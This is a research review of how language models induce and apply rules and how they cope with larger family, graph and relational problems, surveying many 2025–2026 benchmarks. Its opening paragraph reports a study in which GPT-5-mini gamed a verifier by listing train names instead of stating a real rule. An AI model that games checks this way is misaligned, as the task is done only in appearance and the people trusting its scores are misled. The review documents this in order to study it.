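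An answer can pass without being a rule. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* that some reasoning models listed which trains were eastbound instead of saying what those trains had in common. The researchers detected this by renaming the trains and running the same answer again, since a real rule still works after the renaming but a list of names fails. GPT-5-mini never did this at low effort but did so 84 times at high effort. Even if all 84 had counted as solved among SLR-Bench's 1,000 test problems, they would explain only about 8 of the 22 points the model gained between those settings.

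### Whether models check their first guess

Newer tests examine more closely how a model uses its guesses. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) adapts a psychology experiment from 1960. The model sees three items that fit a hidden category and has to discover the category. For example, it might see three vertebrates when the category is "animal". It has up to 20 turns to propose other sets of three and learn whether they fit.

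If the rule is "animal" and the model guesses "vertebrate", proposing more vertebrates will never expose the mistake, because all vertebrates are animals. The model has to try something that isn't a vertebrate, such as an insect. In the graph example, a point with three links is the informative test under either guess.

GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75% of games, and the best model without reasoning training, DeepSeek-V3.1, in 41%. The more often a model proposed items it expected to fit, the worse it did, with a rank correlation of −0.78 across the 12 models. Such items made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests, compared with 66% to 82% for the models without reasoning training. But two small reasoning models, GPT-5-Nano and Qwen3.5-9B, found the category in only 12% and 21% of games, fewer than any model without reasoning training. This is another reason to be careful with comparisons like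 the one in chess, where the reasoning models were sometimes much smaller.

In *HERO'S JOURNEY*, Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) made sure that the examples determine the rule. The models play a text game in which, for instance, a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it and the guardian's role determines the colour. Suppose a ranger who is a prophet needs a large red weapon, and a captain who is a chirurgeon needs a short purple one. These two cases don't show whether "ranger" or "prophet" accounts for the size, so the game includes examples that change one trait at a time.

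The researchers scored the stated rule and the play separately. The play score is the success rate multiplied by an efficiency of (n/t − 1)/(n − 1), where n is the number of tries that exhaustive guessing would need and t is the number the model used. With n = 9, success on the third try gives an efficiency of 0.25. On average, seven human players beat the strongest model by 13% on play and by 30% on stating the rule. Some models played fairly well but hardly ever stated the right rule. On one task, their scores followed what they would get by copying items from the examples.

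Replacing ordinary names with invented ones made very little difference in this game but a large one in Pashby's families. This is probably because a model can easily infer "aunt" from "parent" and "sibling", but could not infer the game's rule from "ranger" and "berserker" even before they were replaced. Anshun Zheng and colleagues tried four techniques, including ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with actions. The gains were limited to tasks about choosing an item, with no reliable improvement on tasks about the order of actions.

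### Training on one kind of reasoning

If finding and applying rules were unrelated skills, practice at one would not help with the other. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, tested whether it does by training Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on written solutions to one kind of problem at a time. The deduction problems were to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula, and the induction problems were to find the next number in a sequence. The abduction problems, which involve reasoning back from a result to a possible cause, were to find facts that would make a given conclusion true.

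Training on deduction helped with another kind of problem in 12 of 16 setups, and training on induction did so in 7. In the setup that worked best for Qwen3-8B, deduction training raised its score on the logical formulas from about 80% to 92%. Training on number sequences raised it to 89%, which is hard to tell apart from 92% with 100 test problems. Abduction training lowered it to 75%.

Cao and colleagues then used five datasets in ordinary language, including detective puzzles and claims from Twitter. These problems differ from the training data in both wording and rules. The largest gain was 14.60 points. The researchers rank deduction first, then induction, then abduction, but the choice of problem made very little difference for Qwen3-8B, whose best averages were 70.14%, 69.49% and 69.34%. The best averages for Llama-3.1-8B were 58.70%, 57.58% and 56.79%.

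These best deduction results came from solutions written by Llama-3.3-70B, which solved only 33% of the deduction test problems itself. The researchers didn't remove solutions with wrong answers, so many of the solutions that helped were probably wrong. On the logical and numerical problems, this teacher's solutions lowered Qwen3-8B's score in 43 of 48 cases. The models may have learned both a general habit of working through a problem, which helped with ordinary text, and faulty methods, which hurt where every step had to be right. Cao and colleagues didn't train a model on the answers alone, so it isn't clear how much of the transfer came from the written steps.

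## Whether models trained to reason cope with larger problems

In 2024, GPT-4 found nearly all the uncles in families of ten and very few in families of twenty. Its reasoning may have become less accurate with more people to track, or it may have lacked the space to write out every step of a correct method. More space would fix the second problem but might not fix the first. Reasoning models help distinguish these explanations because their developers train them, usually by reinforcement learning, to write at length before they answer.

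### DeepSeek-R1 on families and graphs

In June 2025, So and colleagues gave family and graph tasks to DeepSeek's R1, which was trained to reason, and to DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which were not. They used 100 problems for each task at each size. The prompts contained no examples, so the larger problems were not out of distribution relative to anything in the prompt. In the "Connectivity" task, the model must identify which points are joined by a path of any length, and in the "Shortest" task it must give the number of links in the shortest path.

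Each cell gives a model's F1 scores at n = 10, 20 and 40, in that order, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | R1 | V3 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| HasSister | 0.803, 0.975, 0.893 | 0.542, 0.529, 0.590 | 0.516, 0.599, 0.667 |
| IsGrandson | 0.778, 0.921, 0.000 | 0.180, 0.003, 0.000 | 0.070, 0.000, 0.000 |
| IsAunt | 0.980, 0.832, 0.000 | 0.197, 0.003, 0.000 | 0.017, 0.000, 0.000 |
| IsPaternalGreatAunt | 0.390, 0.367, 0.000 | 0.065, 0.000, 0.000 | 0.000, 0.000, 0.000 |
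| Connectivity | 0.743, 0.432, 0.103 | 0.561, 0.153, 0.070 | 0.400, 0.161, 0.000 |
| Shortest | 0.969, 0.446, 0.201 | 0.491, 0.243, 0.238 | 0.466, 0.060, 0.000 |

R1 scored by far the highest at n = 10 and n = 20. It scored 0.921 on grandsons at n = 20, where GPT-4o scored 0, so a family of twenty is not too large for a language model. R1 did better on sisters and grandsons at n = 20 than at n = 10, perhaps because a single error lowers the score more when a small family has only a few correct pairs.

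The comparison between R1 and V3 is the most useful one because both models received the same prompt and share a base model. DeepSeek's own report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), shows that this base model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, although So and colleagues describe V3 as a smaller, lighter version of R1. The gap between 0.003 and 0.921 on grandsons therefore reflects how DeepSeek trained the models after the base stage, including how much they learned to write, rather than their size or prompt.

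R1's low scores on paternal great-aunts may come from how the task defines the term. In ordinary English, a paternal great-aunt is a sister of one's father's father or father's mother. The printed rule instead covers the sisters of either grandfather, including the mother's father. If the answer key followed that rule and the prompt gave only the relation's name, as the printed prompt for grandsons does, a model that applied the ordinary meaning without error would match the key only on the father's father's sisters. If each grandparent had the same number of sisters, its precision, recall and F1 score would all be 0.5. R1 scored 0.390 and 0.367. The task is also harder than the others, but a mismatch in definitions would help explain why doubling the size of the family made so little difference.

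### An answer with 1,600 entries

At n = 40, all three models scored 0.000 on every family relation between two people. A full answer is a 40-by-40 matrix, or 1,600 entries, which takes about 3,200 tokens. Answers scored 0 if they weren't in valid JSON, the format the prompt requested, or if the matrix had the wrong shape. A model could therefore identify every grandson but still score 0 because it left out one row.

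A row is easy to leave out. In the paper's example of a family of ten, none of the 24 facts mentions P6, but the answer still needs a row and a column of zeros for P6.

So and colleagues looked at failed runs and found cases where R1's reasoning had stopped partway and the matrix was incomplete or malformed. They blame token limits for most of the collapse but don't report how many answers failed this way. The scores of zero support their explanation. An average that rounds to 0.000 over 100 problems means the scores add up to less than 0.05, while a single complete matrix with one correct grandson out of 30, and no false ones, would score 0.065. Bad reasoning would normally leave at least a few correct pairs, particularly in a model that scored 0.921 on families half the size.

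R1's score on HasSister also fits this explanation. At n = 40, the model read the same kind of family but presumably needed to write only 40 entries, and it scored 0.893. But HasSister also requires less reasoning than a question about pairs, so the length of the answer isn't the only difference. GPT-4 Turbo's missing answers to truth-value prompts in 2024 fit the explanation as well.

Answer length can't explain all of the low scores. At n = 40, answers to Shortest also have 1,600 entries, but V3 scored almost the same on that task (0.238) as at n = 20 (0.243), so it must have returned many complete matrices. On aunts and grandsons, where V3's scores were near zero from n = 20, many of its answers were probably complete but wrong.

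R1's method also used up output space. In the printed example, it relists all the facts, goes through the family person by person, and checks the same parents and children several times. It states a plan only partway through, which is to find each person's children and then those children's sons. With four times as many people, this method takes at least four times as much writing before R1 starts the matrix.

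### Collapse with tokens to spare

A dispute over the same question began that month with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty. Accuracy fell gradually, then collapsed to near zero at a point that differed between models. Near that point, the models began to write less even as the puzzles got harder. The paper treats this as a basic limit on their reasoning.

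*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replies that the models were avoiding very long answers. One of the puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, where moving N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, so ten disks take 1,023. The models could write a short program that solves the puzzle, which suggests that they had learned the method. But the reply concedes that most models failed before nine disks, well short of any real token limit. The solution for eight disks is only 255 moves long, so the limit did not cause these failures, though the models may still have cut their answers short.

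*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests models on finding one path through a graph, which keeps the answers short. It measures difficulty by "lookahead", the number of rounds of outward search a solver needs to tell which first step is right. In a widely used set of graph problems, the average lookahead is below 2. R1 solved 96% of these problems and OpenAI's o3-mini solved 99%, compared with 79% for V3 and 75% for GPT-4o.

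The researchers then generated graphs with lookaheads of up to 800. Every model's accuracy eventually fell to zero. For the reasoning models, the drop came at a lookahead of roughly 100 to 200, or sooner if the starting point had many branches. R1 and o3-mini rarely hit a length limit, and the models wrote less as the lookahead grew, so truncation can't explain these failures.

The failures came more from misreading the prompt than from faulty logic. The researchers inspected 20 cases by hand in which R1 wrongly concluded that no path existed. In 15 of them it had overlooked a link in the prompt, and in the other 5 it had missed one of the branches at the start. When R1 gave a wrong path, it had invented a link in 16 of 20 cases. After the first mistake, the remaining steps usually made sense. The models also failed on long graphs with no branches, where the only task is to find the next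 link in a shuffled list. When the researchers listed the links in the right order, all the models were nearly perfect.

This supports the idea that a larger problem changes the steps themselves. "Find the link that starts at 860" is a familiar instruction, but it is harder to follow in a list of several hundred links than in a list of ten. Rameshkumar and colleagues go further and conclude that reasoning models can't generalise beyond the complexity of their training examples. But they didn't have the models' training data, and measured complexity in public knowledge graphs and collections of proofs instead.

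Rameshkumar and colleagues' results also make it less likely that So and colleagues' zeros reflect a failure of logic. A graph with two branches and a lookahead of 100 has at least 201 points, and R1's accuracy began to drop only at around that size. But in So and colleagues' test, R1 scored 0.103 on connectivity with 40 points. Rameshkumar and colleagues used the May 2025 version of R1, which may be newer than the one So and colleagues used. The more obvious difference is that they asked for one path, while So and colleagues asked about 1,600 pairs of points.

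### How much writing a graph search needs

In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove a minimum for how much a model must write, as the problem grows, to decide whether a path leads from one point to another. They simplify the language model by assuming that, wherever the input is split in two, the model can carry forward only a short summary of the first part and a few individual tokens that it looks up.

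Suppose the links of a graph come before the cut and the question comes after it. There are far more possible graphs than possible summaries, so some graphs must share a summary. The proof adds decoy links that use up all of the model's look-ups. The model then receives identical information about two different graphs, writes the same steps and gives the same answer to both. The proof uses two graphs of which only one contains the path, so one of the answers is wrong. Each token the model writes gives it a few more look-ups, so to avoid this error it has to write a number of tokens at least proportional to the number of links.

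A model needs far fewer tokens, at minimum, to follow a fixed chain of references, such as finding one person's mother and then her sister. Tomlinson and colleagues show that this takes only one token per reference, however long the list is. In theory, then, finding one person's aunt requires no more writing in a family of forty than in a family of ten. The task set by So and colleagues requires more because the model must answer about everyone.

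The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on graphs of 5 to 101 points, with 500 yes-or-no questions at each size. With reasoning turned off, the model's accuracy soon fell to chance as the graphs grew. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, its accuracy was almost perfect at every size, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to the size of the graph.

These graphs are large but shallow. They have about three links per point, and in a random graph of that kind with 101 points, the shortest path between two points is typically only four or five links long. The researchers note that the random links they added probably created shortcuts.

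*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) tests longer chains, in problems with up to 144 objects. The task is to decide whether two objects belong to the same group, given pairs that do. Reasoning models' error rate stayed below 1% at every size but rose as the chains got longer, as one would expect if each step carries a small risk of error. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning had what the paper calls a "One-Hop Limit".

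### What "think step by step" still adds

Written steps clearly help on these tasks, but it is less clear that users still need to ask for them. Tomlinson and colleagues tested the instruction "think step by step" on GPT-5.2 with its built-in reasoning turned off. The instruction greatly improved accuracy on the path questions. The model usually responded by searching the graph, as it also did when the prompt explicitly described a search procedure. Limiting the steps to 50 or 100 words preserved only part of the improvement, but with a 200-word limit the model was nearly perfect even on graphs with 101 points.

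With built-in reasoning turned on, GPT-5.2 was almost perfect without the instruction, leaving almost no room for improvement. The researchers didn't test the instruction and built-in reasoning together. The experiment by So and colleagues can't fill that gap, because every prompt asked for brief steps. Asking for brevity may even have held back V3 and GPT-4o, while R1 wrote its long reasoning anyway.

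Instructing a model to work step by step also doesn't guarantee useful steps. In another of Tomlinson and colleagues' tasks, the model had to say whether a list contained more 1s than 0s. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.2 often refused to count one digit at a time, even when prompted to, or jumped straight to a wrong total. With reasoning turned on, it was almost always right.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) raises the same doubt about mathematics. Models specialised in reasoning write out complete solutions when given only the problem, so a chain-of-thought prompt may add nothing or may interfere with how they would otherwise work. The paper's evidence comes from maths problems, for which models have seen many worked solutions, and the effect on family or graph problems could differ.

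### Searching a network of citations

Even the newest models have difficulty with some graph searches. In October 2026, *GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) tested eight models on networks of real scientific papers, in which a link means that one paper cites another. The papers came out in or after April 2026, later than the models' training cutoffs, so the links were unlikely to be in their training data. Prompts were up to 200,000 tokens long, and much of that was usually unrelated text, such as computer code or Wikipedia passages. The models had to determine whether a chain of citations connected two papers, choose which of four papers was connected to a given paper, or count all the papers connected to a given paper.

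In these networks, any two connected papers have exactly one route between them, and there are false trails as long as the true route. The table shows accuracy on the yes-or-no questions by the number of papers on the route, with all models at low reasoning effort. Guessing would score 50%.

| Model | 4 papers | 8 papers | 16 papers | 32 papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | not run | 96% | 58% | 53% |
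| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 89% | 68% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97% | 100% | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 94% | 71% | 50% | 51% |

Each column rests on only 28 to 43 questions, so small differences mean little, but the decline is clear. Accuracy also depended on whether the correct answer was "yes" or "no". On routes of 16 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol found 3 of the 20 connections that existed, and Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, found none. Both models almost always answered "no", so they were right on all 20 questions where there was no connection. On routes of 32 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash mostly answered "yes". It found all 21 real connections but also reported a connection in 14 of the 22 questions where there was none.

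Counting was harder still. When the connected group grew from 100 papers to 250, Gemini 3.8 Flash's accuracy dropped from 79% to 25%. Luna and the three Qwen models never counted correctly at any size. In a separate set of 100 counting questions, Luna's typical answer was about 30% of the true number.

The GPT and Gemini models did not run out of room to write, because Tran and Saparov set no limit on their output. Luna averaged only about 740 tokens per answer across the three kinds of question. The groups averaged about 175 papers, so Luna wrote roughly four tokens per paper, too few to write out the titles.

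One experiment suggests that the weaker models stop searching too soon. It added a fifth choice to the multiple-choice questions, "None of these targets is reachable from the source", which was always wrong. Luna's accuracy fell from 68% to 14%, and it wrote about half as much as before. The smallest Qwen model fell from 72% to 15%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed at 97%. The papers and their links were the same as before, so Luna and Qwen had been able to find many of these connections but stopped searching once they could answer that there were none.

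If models stop reasoning too early, higher reasoning effort should help. It did for Luna, whose accuracy on the same 100 questions rose from 38% at low effort to 48% at high effort, with about eight times as many tokens. At high effort, Luna still correctly answered every question it had answered correctly at low effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash's output was 63% longer at high effort, but its accuracy was 66%, compared with 71% at low effort, a difference that could be due to chance. The smallest Qwen model stayed at about 40%, but its output length barely changed, so this was hardly a test of extra reasoning.

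Tran and Saparov conclude that more reasoning effort doesn't reliably help. This fairly describes their results for three models, but they ran GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro only at low effort, so those two models' scores are a poor guide to what they can do. The newest model in the study came out on September 2, 2026, so the results don't show how later models would perform. They also don't show whether current models would fill in So and colleagues' 40-by-40 matrices correctly, because Tran and Saparov asked for one answer at a time.

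## Whether written steps help when many relations must be combined at once

Following a chain of citations can take many steps, but each step involves only two papers. The view that written steps carry over to new problems assumes that the problems can be split up like this. If a single step needs many facts at once, writing more won't help. *Evaluating Relational Reasoning in LLMs with REL* (2026), which introduced a benchmark covering algebra, biology and chemistry, argues that current models fail on such problems for this reason.

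### Two items at a time, or four

The argument relies on relational complexity, a measure psychologists proposed in the 1990s. It is the smallest number of independent items that a solver must consider together to apply one relation. To find Eve's mother's mother's mother, a solver looks up Eve's mother, then that woman's mother, and so on. Each step combines the person reached so far with one new fact, so the complexity is 2 however many steps there are.

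Each number in the grid below is the sum, modulo 7, of the other two numbers in its row and the other two in its column.

| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | ? |

The four neighbours add up to 2 + 3 + 3 + 4 = 12, and subtracting 7 gives the missing number, 5. Changing any of the neighbours would change this sum, so the complexity is 4 by the paper's count.

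But a solver can add the four numbers one at a time, writing 2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 3 = 8, which becomes 1, then 1 + 4 = 5. Each step combines only two numbers, the running total and a new one. The researchers give a complexity of 2 to a chemistry task in which the model decides whether up to 50 molecules all have the same formula, because a solver can compare the molecules one by one. By the same reasoning, the neighbour sum has a complexity of 2.

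So the definition alone can't show that written steps won't help. That requires tests in which models fail even when they have a workable method and enough room to write it out.

### Patterns in grids of numbers

The algebra tasks are based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. In this version, the model sees a grid of numbers, or a stack of grids, with one number missing. It chooses among eight answers, so guessing would score 12.5%. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, which were leading models in late 2025 but no longer are.

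| Rule | Complexity, by the paper's count | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Every number in a row is the same | 1 | Almost perfect |
| Numbers in a row rise or fall by a fixed amount | 2 | Almost perfect |
| Every row has the same numbers in a different order | Length of the row | Claude and Gemini at chance on 30-by-30 grids |
| The last number is the sum of the others, some with minus signs | Length of the row | Only GPT-5.2 above chance on 9-by-9 grids, at 21% |
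| Sum of four earlier numbers | 4 | 56–64% on small stacks, 77–87% on large ones |
| Sum of five earlier numbers | 5 | 41–50% on small stacks, 53–64% on large ones |
| Sum of all neighbours | 6 | About 12% at every size |

The main text refers to six neighbours in the last task, but the program described in the appendix adds only four, as in the grid above. Either way, all three models performed at chance.

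These scores broadly fall as complexity rises, but the sample prompts don't state the rule, so the model has to find it before applying it. In one printed problem, the first grid in the stack has rows 3, 6, 5; 4, 8, 9; and 1, 7, 9. The second has rows 13, 24, 29; 17, 25, 31; and 17, 22 and the missing number. Each number in the second grid is the sum of the same column in the first grid, plus the first-grid number one place to the left, wrapping round at the edge. For example, 24 is the column sum 6 + 8 + 7 plus the 3 to the left of the 6.

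Once a model has found the rule, the answer takes three additions: 5 + 9 + 9 + 7 = 30. Finding the rule is harder, because there are 126 ways to choose four numbers from the first grid. This difficulty also explains why models did better on larger stacks, which contain more examples of the rule but don't lengthen the sum.

The researchers' reading of Claude's answers supports this. On the task with reordered rows, Claude often went back and forth between possible rules until it ran out of tokens. When it settled on a rule, it usually chose the right one and almost always found the missing number.

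In the task with minus signs, a longer row also means more candidate rules. Each column except the last has its own sign, so there are 4 possible sign patterns in a 3-by-3 grid, 256 in a 9-by-9 grid and about 537 million in a 30-by-30 grid. Accuracy could have fallen because the models had to search through more rules rather than because they had to combine more numbers.

Complexity also does not predict which of these tasks is harder. With five-digit numbers, GPT-5.2 scored 91.2% on reordered rows in 9-by-9 grids, which have a complexity of 9. It scored only 24.8% on signed sums in 3-by-3 grids, which have a complexity of 3. Claude's scores were 75.2% and 20.8%.

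### From 4,096 to 16,384 tokens

The researchers conclude that models fail because of the number of items they must combine, not because they take too few reasoning steps. Their evidence includes a test in which they raised the token limit.

| Task | Model | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of four earlier numbers | GPT-5.2 | 64.8% | 66.4% | 68.0% |
| Sum of four earlier numbers | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61.6% | 62.4% | 64.8% |
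| Signed sum, 9-by-9 grid | GPT-5.2 | 15.2% | 16.8% | 17.6% |
| Signed sum, 9-by-9 grid | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.2% | 14.4% | 16.8% |

The researchers generated 125 problems for each rule and size. If each score covers one such set, the gains from the lowest limit to the highest equal two to four more correct answers.

A higher limit can help only if the model was reaching the lower one, and the paper doesn't report how often that happened on these tasks. A limit of 16,384 tokens also doesn't leave much room for the signed sums. Testing one pattern of signs on one row requires eight additions or subtractions, which might take 40 tokens to write out. Testing all 256 patterns would take about 10,000 tokens, and the model would still have to check the patterns that fit against a second row. Reasoning models can write more than this, as QwQ-32B did on some of the renamed block-stacking puzzles.

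On the sums of four numbers, even 4,096 tokens are far more than a model needs to apply the rule, so the errors there probably come from failing to find the rule. The researchers didn't vary the token limit on the neighbour sums, the task that best fits their argument. Their evidence therefore shows that modestly raising the limit helped little on two tasks, but not that the models had enough tokens for a serial method.

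### Finding every member of a group

In the biology task, which has no hidden rule, the model receives DNA sequences and an evolutionary tree. It has to name the distantly related taxa (species or other groups) that share a stretch of DNA. Average accuracy fell from 35% with 4 such taxa to 1% with 25. The number of taxa explained more of the variation in accuracy than prompt length or any other factor the researchers measured.

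An answer counts as correct only if it names every taxon in the group and no others, so accuracy would fall steeply as groups get larger even if each taxon were equally easy to find. Suppose a model finds each taxon 77% of the time, independently of the others. It would find all 4 in 35% of problems (0.77⁴) and all 25 in 0.1% (0.77²⁵). The models' actual accuracy with 25 taxa is slightly higher, at 1%. Errors that add up, as in Liang and colleagues' theorem, could therefore explain the fall without any special difficulty with many taxa at once.

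The researchers also tested written steps directly, with a prompt that told the model to list taxa with matching DNA in each block of the sequences, keep the groups that recurred, check how far apart they were on the tree, and then answer. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the scores for 4 taxa, assuming each taxon stays equally easy to find.

| Taxa | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with steps | Ordinary prompt, expected | Prompt with steps, expected |
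|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 45% | 65% | – | – |
| 10 | 15% | 25% | 14% | 34% |
| 20 | 5% | 10% | 2% | 12% |
| 25 | 5% | 5% | 1% | 7% |

The gain from written steps shrank from 20 points to none, which the researchers attribute to a limit on how many items a model can track in parallel. But if steps raised the share of taxa found from 82% to 90% at every group size, the gain would also nearly disappear in large groups. The scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 problems per row, too few to tell these explanations apart.

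Some of the errors do not look like independent oversights. Gemini often found only part of the group, as the calculation assumes, but Claude sometimes identified the right taxa and then rejected them. GPT-5.2 tended to pick taxa with high numbers. When the researchers ran it five times on each problem and kept the best answer, accuracy rose from 46.7% to 60.0% with 4 taxa but stayed the same with 10 and 20, where it seems to have failed on the same problems each time.

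GPT-5.2's scores followed a less regular pattern on a second biology task, which asked it to choose the best explanation of how several mutations in a protein interact. It scored about 80% with two mutations. On all three sets of proteins that allow the comparison, it did better with four mutations (40% to 47%) than with three (28% to 35%). With five or six mutations it scored 7% to 16%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so it was favouring particular wrong answers.

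### Two routes between the same regions

In *Large Language and Reasoning Models are Shallow Disjunctive Reasoners*, Khalid, Nourollah and Schockaert (2025) studied problems in which no single chain of relations gives the answer and the model has to compare several. The problems concern regions on a map, where exactly one of eight relations holds between any two regions. Given the relation between regions A and B and the relation between B and C, a composition table lists the relations that can hold between A and C. The table often leaves several possibilities, whereas in a family a mother's brother is always an uncle.

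Suppose a forest borders a lake, and the lake lies well inside a county. The forest also partly overlaps a nature reserve, which borders the county from outside. Reasoning through the lake allows a different set of relations between the forest and the county than reasoning through the reserve.

| Relation of forest to county | Possible, given the lake | Possible, given the reserve |
|---|---|---|
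| Separate | No | Yes |
| Bordering from outside | No | Yes |
| Partly overlapping | Yes | Yes |
| Identical | No | No |
| Forest inside county, touching its border | Yes | No |
| Forest well inside county | Yes | No |
| County inside forest, touching its border | No | Yes |
| County well inside forest | No | Yes |

The route through the lake leaves three possibilities, and the route through the reserve leaves five. Only partial overlap is on both lists, so that is the answer. A solver can work this out in writing by listing the possibilities from the first route and crossing out those the second excludes, but it can't get the answer by following only one route.

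Khalid and colleagues gave the models the whole composition table, so the models only had to apply it. The researchers ran similar tests on periods of time, where two periods can be related in 13 possible ways. The results table shows the accuracy of o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, on 50 problems of each kind.

| Links in each path | Number of paths | Regions | Periods of time |
|---|---|---|---|
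| 5 | 2 | 68% | 56% |
| 8 | 3 | 56% | 34% |
| 8 | 4 | 44% | 36% |
| 9 | 1 | 90% | 78% |
| 9 | 2 | 48% | 44% |
| 9 | 3 | 30% | 30% |

o3-mini did well on problems with nine links and one path, but adding a second path nearly halved its accuracy. Independent errors on each path can't fully explain the drop. If the model got each path right 90% of the time, a second path would lower its accuracy only to 81%.

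However, the extra difficulty may come from the paths themselves rather than from comparing the lists, because each path is also harder when there are several. A single path has to settle the answer alone, so it ends with one possibility, whereas each of several paths can end with a list, and the model may have to look up every item on that list at the next link.

The models also used an inefficient method. In one printed problem, the paths split and rejoin, with 3, 5, 5 and 2 branches at successive stages, which makes 3 × 5 × 5 × 2 = 150 routes from start to finish. A solver that compares the branches each time they rejoin needs to examine only 15 branches. According to Khalid and colleagues, the necessary work grows only in proportion to the number of regions, but the reasoning models tried to trace complete routes and missed many of them.

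On some problems, o3-mini failed because it reached its limit of 15,000 tokens and returned nothing. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote less as the number of paths increased and seemed to stop reasoning early.

Written reasoning still seems to have helped. Ordinary models told to reply with a single number scored close to chance on all but the smallest problems, unless the researchers fine-tuned them. Chance is 12.5% on the region problems, so even o3-mini's 30% with three paths is an improvement over near-chance scores, though the scores come from different models.

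### A fact that is not on the path

Family problems can also require more than one path. *When No Paths Lead to Rome* (Das, Peñaloza and colleagues, 2025) introduced NoRA, a benchmark in which the decisive fact often concerns someone who isn't on any path between the two people in the question. In one example, person 23 is the maternal aunt of person 11, whose sex isn't stated. Person 37 is a parent of person 11 and has no sons, so person 11 must be female and is therefore person 23's niece. Person 37 doesn't connect the other two, but without the fact about that person's children, the model can't choose between "niece" and "nephew".

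The researchers count how many off-path links the shortest solution uses. They gave OpenAI's o3 all the benchmark's rules, including obvious ones such as the rule for "a grandchild's grandparent", along with two worked examples. Accuracy was nearly perfect when the solution used no off-path links and dropped sharply when it used three. o3 solved none of the problems with three off-path links that took seven steps of deduction.

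o3 did slightly better on some longer problems because it treated the inference that a sibling's sibling is a sibling as a single step. The benchmark has no such rule, so proving this takes at least four steps.

Each step in these problems combines only a few facts. Person 37 has no sons, which determines person 11's sex, and that in turn determines the relation. The difficulty is more likely in noticing which of the story's 30 to 75 facts is relevant. An exemplar that only follows the chain of links from one person to the other wouldn't teach a model to look for facts outside that chain.

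Strict scoring probably exaggerates the drop. Das and colleagues required o3 to give the most specific relation, so "aunt" would be wrong if the answer was "maternal aunt". Their tests of small networks trained on the benchmark show the effect of such scoring. One network, trained on problems with no more than two off-path links and tested on problems with at least three, gave a completely correct answer only 3.7% of the time, but its F1 score, which gives partial credit, was 50.4%.

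### One chain of up to 100 steps

If relational complexity were the main obstacle, models should do well on long chains that involve only two items at a time. McPheat and colleagues tested such chains in an ordinary-English version of their directions benchmark. Each sentence places one object relative to another, and the question asks for the direction between the two ends of the chain. At each step, a solver needs only its current position and the next sentence. The exemplars had up to 10 steps and the tests up to 100.

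Accuracy still collapsed as the number of steps grew. o4-mini fell from near-perfect scores on one step to 52% on 10, 36% on 20 and 17% on 50, which is close to guessing. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate over the longest chains, but their accuracy dropped significantly at 50 steps and approached chance at 100. Models can therefore fail on a long chain even when every step is simple.

How the problem is presented also matters. On nine-step chains, o3-mini scored 39% on McPheat and colleagues' test but 90% on Khalid and colleagues' single paths between regions. McPheat and colleagues shuffled the sentences and varied their wording, so the model had to search for each link, while Khalid and colleagues supplied a compact list of numbered links. The two tests also use different relations, but the gap in scores is about as large as the gap between problems with a single path and those with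 two.

McPheat and colleagues also had models translate the sentences into logical facts and pass them to a solver. With 10 steps, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 21% to about 90%, and with 50 steps from 18% to about 60%, even though half of the problems given to the solver contained irrelevant sentences. The model can translate each sentence separately, without tracking a position from one sentence to the next. GPT-4o could therefore read most of the individual relations correctly and lost accuracy mainly when it had to combine them itself.
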